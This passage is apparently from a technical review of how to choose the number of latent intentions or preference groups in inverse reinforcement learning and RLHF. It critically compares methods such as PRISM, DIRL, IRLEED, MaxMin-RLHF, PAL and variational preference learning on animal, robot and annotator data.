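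The name "tired" has less support, because nobody measured fatigue. A mouse may go home because it is tired, feels safer there, or has finished drinking, and the data do not show which. Studies of the same labyrinth data agree on where the mice go, but they call this intention "home" or explain it as seeking shelter.

The "exploring" intention is also doubtful. In the fitted chain, an exploring mouse is more likely to switch to "tired" on the next step than to continue exploring, so the average run of exploration lasts less than two moves. The intention may represent random turns rather than a lasting aim.

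With the two spouts, mice under "exploitation" stayed after a success and switched after an error. They chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 64% under "disengaged" and 56% under "exploration". These differences show that the three policies are distinct, but they don't independently support the names, because the model inferred the intentions from the same choices. The names get a little more support from timing, because "exploration" mostly appeared in the first few trials after the water had moved and was more common when the mouse had just been exploiting.

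### A recurrent network in place of the chain

PRISM, whose developers include two of the researchers behind HIQL, replaces the Markov chain with a recurrent neural network. Such a network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary of what it has read. PRISM alternates between three steps:

1. The network reads the states and actions and outputs K weights for each step. These replace the fixed mixture weights when the method computes the responsibilities.
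2. The network trains to predict these responsibilities. Optional penalties discourage its weights from changing abruptly.
3. For each intention, the method solves one IRL problem with the responsibilities as weights.

In the test with the hidden counter, the developers gave PRISM the correct number of intentions (K = 2), so the test does not show whether PRISM can find that number itself. They report that PRISM lost the least value under both aims, but their table contradicts this for reaching the goal, where a single reward lost 2.06 and PRISM lost 2.40. For giving up, PRISM lost 5.60, compared with 6.12 for HIQL and 6.74 for the single reward.

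The developers compared values of K on two real data sets. One consists of 238 trajectories of 500 steps each from the water-restricted mice in the labyrinth. The other, BridgeData V2, contains recordings of people controlling a robot arm. The developers clustered its images into 2,048 states and its movements into 32 actions. The table shows the log likelihood of held-out data, where higher is better. The values appear to be averages per action.

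| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse labyrinth | −0.871 | −0.760 | −0.646 | −0.587 | −0.546 | −0.521 |
| Robot arm | −2.522 | −1.813 | −1.430 | −1.166 | −0.969 | −0.824 |

Neither row has a peak. For the mice, the developers chose three intentions and said the scores plateau from four onwards. But going from three intentions to six improves the score by 0.125, more than the 0.114 gained by going from two to three. The curve flattens, but it has no clear stopping point. The developers also chose three because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and because Ke and colleagues had used three.

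For the robot arm, the paper shows results for four intentions because with five or more, the segments became very short and hard to name. According to the paper, intentions beyond the "true number of behavioral modes" break the trajectories into fragments. But the paper has no independent measure of the true number, which was inferred from whether the segments made sense to the researchers.

The rising scores may come partly from how PRISM computes its weights. According to the paper's description, the network's input at each step includes the action the model is supposed to explain. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random. A model that predicts the turn from the past can do no better than a log likelihood of −0.69. But if one intention always produces left turns and another always produces right turns, a network that receives the turn as input can select the matching intention and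 score close to 0. Testing on held-out data does not prevent this, because the network also receives the held-out actions as input.

If the published scores use these weights, they do not measure prediction, and adding intentions can improve them until there is one for every action (four in the labyrinth and 32 for the robot arm). The penalties on abrupt changes limit this improvement in the labyrinth, but the developers set them to zero for the robot arm, where the scores also rise faster. For the same reason, it may be unfair to compare PRISM's score in the labyrinth (−0.65) with the lower score of the model of Ke and colleagues (−0.73).

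The choice of network matters as much as K. With three intentions and a transformer in place of the recurrent network, the labyrinth score was −0.871, the same as with one intention. One would expect this if the weights the transformer gave to each intention barely changed from step to step, because mixing three policies in fixed proportions produces another policy, which a single unrestricted reward can represent equally well.

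The BIC does not give a consistent answer either. Applied to PRISM's training scores for the labyrinth, it would choose at least five intentions, whether one counts trajectories or steps as observations. With HIQL's Markov chain, it chose two for the same group of mice. The two studies prepared the recordings differently, and HIQL used trajectories that earlier researchers had clustered and aligned to reduce their variability, so the difference in K cannot be due to the mice alone.

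PRISM's developers named the labyrinth intentions "water", "home" and "explore". The first two policies lead clearly to the port and the entrance. The third has no main destination and favours no action strongly, so it could represent exploration or steps that fit neither of the other policies. The segments tend to change when a mouse reaches the water or home. This only weakly supports the names, because a policy for reaching a place stops explaining the behaviour once the mouse arrives and moves on.

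For the robot arm, the names are "approach/depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". The developers based them on the video frames and found similar segments across different objects and settings. They did not compare the segments with labels from people who had not seen the model's output. Such a comparison would be easy with this data set and would show whether four is a natural number of phases.

### Reward weights that drift

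An animal's thirst may fade gradually. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow introduced in 2022, allows for this by adding up several reward maps with changing weights:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(t)\, g_k(s)$$

Here g_k(s) is the value of state s on map k, and w_k(t) is that map's weight at time t. Each weight changes by a small random amount from one time step to the next. A researcher must still choose K, which is now the number of maps. Two maps, one for water and one for home, can represent any mixture of the two aims.

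This makes the number of maps hard to compare with a number of intentions. If a mouse's interest in water falls evenly from 1 to 0, one water map with a changing weight is enough. A model with fixed rewards has to approximate the decline in steps. Two rewards can keep the error within 0.25 and five within 0.1, so with more data the model would tend to add intentions, as it does when the component model has the wrong shape.

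Zhu and colleagues fitted DIRL to both labyrinth groups with one to four maps. Its predictions improved only slightly with more maps for the water-restricted mice and not at all for the others. HIQL predicted better, and they conclude that intentions probably change in steps. But the two methods also learn rewards differently. In their simulation, HIQL already did better than DIRL with only one intention each, so its advantage cannot all come from how it models switching.

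Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, combine drifting weights with motifs, which are patterns of states and actions learned from how one state leads to another. A weighted sum of motifs gives the action values. In the labyrinth, they use 127 motifs because there are 127 nodes, and fewer motifs could not represent all the possible transitions. This number depends on the maze and would be the same however many aims the mouse had. The three aims (seeking water, going home and exploring) come from a separate algorithm that divides the trajectories.

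For mice moving freely in a cage, the researchers increased the number of motifs until the model stopped getting better at telling real actions from mismatched ones, and settled on 64. They then tested whether the motifs combine or the model only smooths the changes between separate states. The largest motif had only about 11% of the total weight, even in the middle of a behaviour such as grooming. A simple classifier recovered human labels for six behaviours from the motif weights with 96% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 62% when the researchers reduced the weights to 64 separate states and smoothed the changes before classifying.

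The first result depends on how one defines the motifs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the motifs with suitable combinations of one another leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A behaviour that uses one motif in one version may therefore use several in another. The second result probably overstates the difference. The researchers randomly split individual video frames between training and test data, so nearly every test frame had a neighbour in the training data 1/30 of a second away. Because the weights change smoothly, a classifier could often find the right label by matching a test frame to its neighbours. Reducing the weights to 64 states removes much of the detail this matching needs.

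## Is a fixed list of intentions needed at all?

Drifting reward weights let one animal move gradually from one aim to another. People may also differ by degree. Some drivers strongly dislike leaving the road, others hardly mind, and many fall in between. Such a population has no K\* to discover, and K only sets how coarsely a model divides a continuous range.

Suppose the penalty that drivers attach to leaving the road is spread evenly between 0 and 6 points. If a model divides the drivers into K equal bands and gives each band its average penalty, the variance within each band is 1/K² of the original variance. Two bands leave 25% of it, three leave 11%, and four leave 6%. Each added band improves the fit, but no number of bands stands out as the right one.

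The best K then depends on the amount of data. Suppose we can estimate each driver's penalty from his recordings with a standard error of 3 points, and we already know which band each of N drivers belongs to. The average squared error is about 3/K² from differences within the bands, plus 9K/N from estimating each band's penalty. The total is lowest at four bands for 100 drivers and at eight bands for 800, even though both groups come from the same population.

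Some aims don't come in degrees. One driver wants to reach the station and another the office, and nobody heads for a point halfway between them. If a model assumed a bell-shaped spread of rewards around the average, its most typical driver would be one who doesn't care which place he reaches, even if no such driver exists.

A short list is also easier to use. An analyst can inspect four rewards, name them and decide what to do about each, but doing this for 500 individual rewards is hard. Even researchers who start with individual rewards may therefore end up grouping them. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) describes a study in which researchers learned a separate set of reward weights for each participant after each of three phases, then clustered the weights. They used silhouette analysis, which compares a point's distance to its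 own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one, to choose three clusters. They sorted the participants into four groups, presumably because some participants moved between clusters. Eight participants consistently prioritized a suitable workload, and seven prioritized making progress.

### A separate reward for every demonstrator

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, avoid K by giving every task its own reward. A task can be one expert's attempt at a new problem, or one of several experts' approaches to the same problem. The model connects the tasks through a shared prior:

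1. Draw a distribution of rewards for the whole population, and a distribution of precision (the inverse of temperature).
2. For each task, draw a reward and a precision from these distributions.
3. Generate the demonstration from the soft-optimal policy for that reward and precision.

The shared prior pulls individual estimates towards the rest of the population. Suppose walkers' probabilities of going left follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a weight equal to ten observed turns. A walker who goes left three times out of three then gets an estimate of (6 + 3) / (10 + 3) = 0.69, whereas his own record alone would give 1. If he goes left 30 times out of 30, the estimate rises to 36/40 = 0.90. A model of this kind also estimates the weight from the data. If walkers hardly differ, the weight is large and everyone's estimate stays close to the average.

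The analyst still has to choose the form of the prior. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf mostly use a Dirichlet distribution, which makes each reward a set of non-negative values that sum to one over the states. They consider the soft-optimal policy hard to justify and also offer a version without it. That version infers which policies could have produced the demonstrations, calculates how much value each would lose under each candidate reward, and favours rewards with small losses.

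One test used 20 simulated tasks in random environments, with one 50-step demonstration for each. The version with soft-optimal policies lost less value than a model with one common reward, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. The common-reward model slowly got worse as tasks were added, because it had to fit all their different rewards with a single one. However, the simulated rewards came from the same kind of hierarchical Dirichlet model that the method assumes, so the test doesn't show how well the method would do if the tasks fell into a few sharply separated groups.

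### One shared reward with individual errors

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everyone should be maximising the same reward but that each person gets it slightly wrong. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i the policy

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\{\beta_i\, Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\}$$

where θ holds the shared reward weights, ε_i is the person's deviation from them, and β_i is the person's precision. The fitting procedure adjusts ε_i until the model's feature counts match those of demonstrator i. It adjusts θ to match everyone at once, and more precise demonstrators count for more. The method has to know who produced each demonstration, whereas Zhu and colleagues infer both reward and temperature groups from unlabelled recordings.

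The demonstrations don't determine how much of each demonstrator's reward is shared and how much is deviation. If three drivers have penalties of 3, 4 and 8 for leaving the road, a shared penalty of 5 with deviations of −2, −1 and 3 predicts the same behaviour as a shared penalty of 0 with deviations of 3, 4 and 8. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the solution is not unique and that the model could learn a shared reward of zero. They therefore penalise the squared deviations in the neural network version. In the example, the sum of those squares is smallest when the shared penalty is 5, the drivers' average.

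The method in effect treats the average as the truth, which makes sense if people's errors cancel out. Errors tended to cancel out in the main simulation because the researchers drew the deviations from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Each data set contained 40 demonstrations from each of five imperfect demonstrators on a grid. Across 121 combinations of accuracy and precision, IRLEED performed 30.3% better on average than ordinary maximum entropy IRL.

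A test on Atari games combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of human players, whose screens had different colours and frame rates. In Space Invaders, adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910, while the same learner without individual terms stayed at about 755. Each score is an average over only five runs, but Q\*bert gave a similar result. These experiments show that IRLEED can make use of imperfect demonstrators, but they don't test it on people with different aims, for whom the average might be a reward that nobody has.

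### Groups of annotators

Developers of language models face the same choice between groups and individuals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\{r(B) - r(A)\}}$$

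This is a soft choice between two actions at temperature 1, so a person's comparisons play the same role as a demonstration. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review by statisticians, connects disagreement among annotators to hierarchical models, in which individual differences follow a common distribution.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the number of groups. Each round of its algorithm, a version of EM, assigns each person entirely to the group whose reward model makes all of that person's comparisons most probable, rather than using responsibilities.

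The language model is then trained to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators split between two opposite sets of preferences. With the number of groups correctly set to two, the algorithm had sorted all 60 into the right groups after four rounds.

A single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's comparisons correctly when the two groups were equally large. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than chance. These results come from simulated annotators and models that are now old, but they show clearly that a reward model shared by two groups can predict the minority's preferences badly.

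The number of groups matters especially for this training goal, because only the worst-off group counts. Merging a minority into a majority removes the minority's protection. Adding a spurious group can be just as harmful, since a reward fitted to the noise of three annotators could steer the whole language model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses part of this problem by using everyone's data to learn the features on which all the rewards depend. It warns that a minority's separate reward can be very unreliable when the minority provides few comparisons. *MPO* (2025) also objects that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that several reward models take a lot of computation.

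### Mixing prototypes

In *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), each person has an ideal point in a space of responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, with positive weights that sum to one, so people don't have to belong to a single group. Training fits the space, the prototypes and each person's weights together. For a new person, it's enough to learn the weights.

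The number of prototypes can differ from the number of groups. Suppose three groups prefer answers of 100, 200 and 300 words respectively. Two prototypes at 100 and 300 words can represent all three groups, because the middle group is an equal mix of both. Prototypes at 50 and 350 words would fit just as well, so it is risky to name prototypes as if they were real kinds of people.

When the simulated people did belong to distinct groups, K still had much the same effect as in a mixture. Chen and colleagues created two to six groups with different interests, such as art or mathematics, each with 10,000 members. With enough comparisons per person, accuracy approached 100% as K approached the true number of groups. New people needed more comparisons at larger K because more weights had to be learned for each person. In another simulation, using several prototypes made predictions worse when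 there were too few comparisons per person.

Real data gave a different picture. The table shows how often PAL predicted people's choices between two summaries of Reddit posts.

| | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 59.28% | 59.66% | 59.51% |
| New people | 59.20% | 59.45% | 59.15% |

Extra prototypes hardly helped. One reason may be that the annotators followed a strict rubric, and the people who ran the data collection monitored how well the annotators' answers agreed with their own. Chen and colleagues argue that such rubrics remove the differences that PAL is meant to find. The second row is also weak evidence about the value of groups, because every new person received the same average of the prototypes instead of individual weights.

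### A continuous vector for each person

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each person's preferences with a vector z instead of using groups or prototypes. One network, the encoder, takes a few of the person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over z. A second network scores responses given z. Training rewards accurate predictions of the person's other comparisons and penalises distributions of z that differ from a fixed prior.

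The method needs several comparisons from the same person, but no label for that person's type. Poddar and colleagues tested it with simulated people who each judged responses by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two types of people, a single reward model based on GPT-2 predicted the preferred response 49.8% of the time, and the new method 74.8%. With four types, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. They had removed comparisons on which everyone agreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary data.

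In the experiment with two types, the vectors formed two visible clusters, although the method had no setting for the number of types. This is encouraging, but *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows cases where the vectors collapse and different types of people become indistinguishable. The penalty on z makes this possible, because it is zero when everyone is given the prior. An analyst who counted clusters in collapsed vectors would find one, however many types there were.

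Related methods represent a person's reward as a weighted sum of a few basis rewards. They replace K with the number of basis rewards, which *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) calls J. *LoRe* (2025) learns the basis without predefined categories of users and fits only the weights for each new person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that LoRe requires the weights to be positive and sum to one, like PAL's. Without such a rule, the individual basis rewards have no fixed meaning, like the motifs in the mouse experiments.

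All these alternatives to a list of intentions require other choices, and most of them need data that a mixture can do without:

| Method | What the analyst fixes instead of K | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prior (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf) | Form of the prior | Enough tasks to show how rewards vary |
| IRLEED (Beliaev and Pedarsani) | Penalty on deviations | Identities, and errors that roughly cancel |
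| Continuous vector (Poddar and colleagues) | Length of the vector and its prior | Several comparisons from each person |
| Basis rewards (LoRe and similar methods) | Number of basis rewards | Identities, and people who differ in many ways |

### Why few comparisons hide the groups

Most comparisons don't help distinguish groups of people because most people answer them the same way. Poddar and colleagues simulated two people who agreed on the best and worst of four pets but not on the order of the other two. A single reward model was right on 94.9% of all comparisons but only 63.3% of the disputed ones.

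Suppose two equally large groups disagree on one comparison in ten, and people follow their group's preference 80% of the time. Someone who makes 20 comparisons sees two disputed ones on average, and 12% of people see none. Even an analyst who already knows both groups' rewards would assign only about 80% of people to the right group. With 200 comparisons per person, that rises to more than 99%.

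Counting the groups is harder still, because the evidence comes from the same person's answers to several disputed comparisons. If 1,000 people make 20 comparisons each, fitting two groups instead of one raises the log likelihood by about 98. If 4,000 people make five each, the total is still 20,000 comparisons, but the gain is only about 25. Asking fewer people more questions is therefore better for counting groups.

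Even a log-likelihood gain of 98 units may be too small for the BIC to detect a second group. If a reward has 100 weights, a second group adds 101 parameters, and with 1,000 people the BIC penalty grows by about 698 points. The BIC doubles the log-likelihood, so the real difference between the groups offsets 196 of those points, and fitting noise would offset roughly 100 more. The BIC would therefore choose one group, although there are two.

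In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues reached the same performance with half as many questions by selecting the comparisons expected to reveal most about a person's vector. Pooling data across people also helps. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reports that clustering people by individually learned rewards becomes unreliable when each person provides little data. Its method learns the groups and their rewards together, much as EM does, and found better groups than these baselines.

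Recent work has not settled how to choose the number of groups. In *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025), the learner is given neither the groups nor their number. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a preliminary study, describes its algorithm as finding the optimal number of clusters. However, the algorithm assigns N people to K clusters, so it can leave some clusters empty but cannot find more than K.

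*Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) chooses four groups for 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. It adds groups until the fit improves only slowly, a rule known as the elbow criterion. However, the method uses only the number of people who ranked one kind above another, so it discards which answers came from the same person. It also represents each group by a single ranking. Random differences between people with similar tastes could therefore make extra groups look useful.

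*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) asks whether one model can infer a new person's reward directly from a few comparisons, which would remove the need to choose a number of intentions. The difficulty then shifts to the training data, which must include people similar enough to the new person.

### Choosing K by its effect on decisions

If K is a matter of resolution, an analyst can choose it by what the model is for. The rule is to keep adding intentions only while decisions for new people improve:

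1. Set some people aside, with all their recordings or comparisons.
2. For each K, fit the model to everyone else.
3. Use a few recordings or comparisons from each person set aside to compute the responsibilities, and let the system make its decision.
4. Score that decision with the rest of the person's data, or by asking the person.
5. Choose the smallest K after which the score no longer improves by an amount that matters.

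The available decisions limit how many intentions can be useful. If an assistant can only give short, medium or long answers, and can find out which length someone likes best by asking a few questions, three groups are enough even if preferences vary continuously. The useful number also depends on the purpose. For example, the twelve Reacher clusters were useful for imitating the robot's movements but too many for learning its six rewards.

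*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) comes close to this procedure. The paper varied the number of preference clusters and compared how well the resulting language models performed, including at predicting which film someone would watch next. Too few clusters limited personalisation, and more clusters helped. A separate test kept ten clusters but assigned people to them at random. The paper concluded that the benefit depends on the quality of the groups and not merely on having them. A procedure that chooses K by use should include such a test, because a model with more groups also has more freedom to fit the data.

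This rule doesn't estimate K\*, because a finer division may become useful with more data per person, and a different decision may need different groups. The rule also requires a way to score decisions, which is easy with comparisons because the person has already said which response is better. Scoring is harder with recorded behaviour, because nobody observes a driver's reward. Correctly predicting the driver's next turn is only a proxy for whether the driver would be happy with the route.

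An average score can also hide rare intentions. In the train station, giving the threats their own reward would affect only two of 500 recordings, so it would barely change the share of correct decisions. The threats might still be the most important group in the model. The analyst therefore has to decide how bad a missed threat is compared with a false alarm before comparing values of K.
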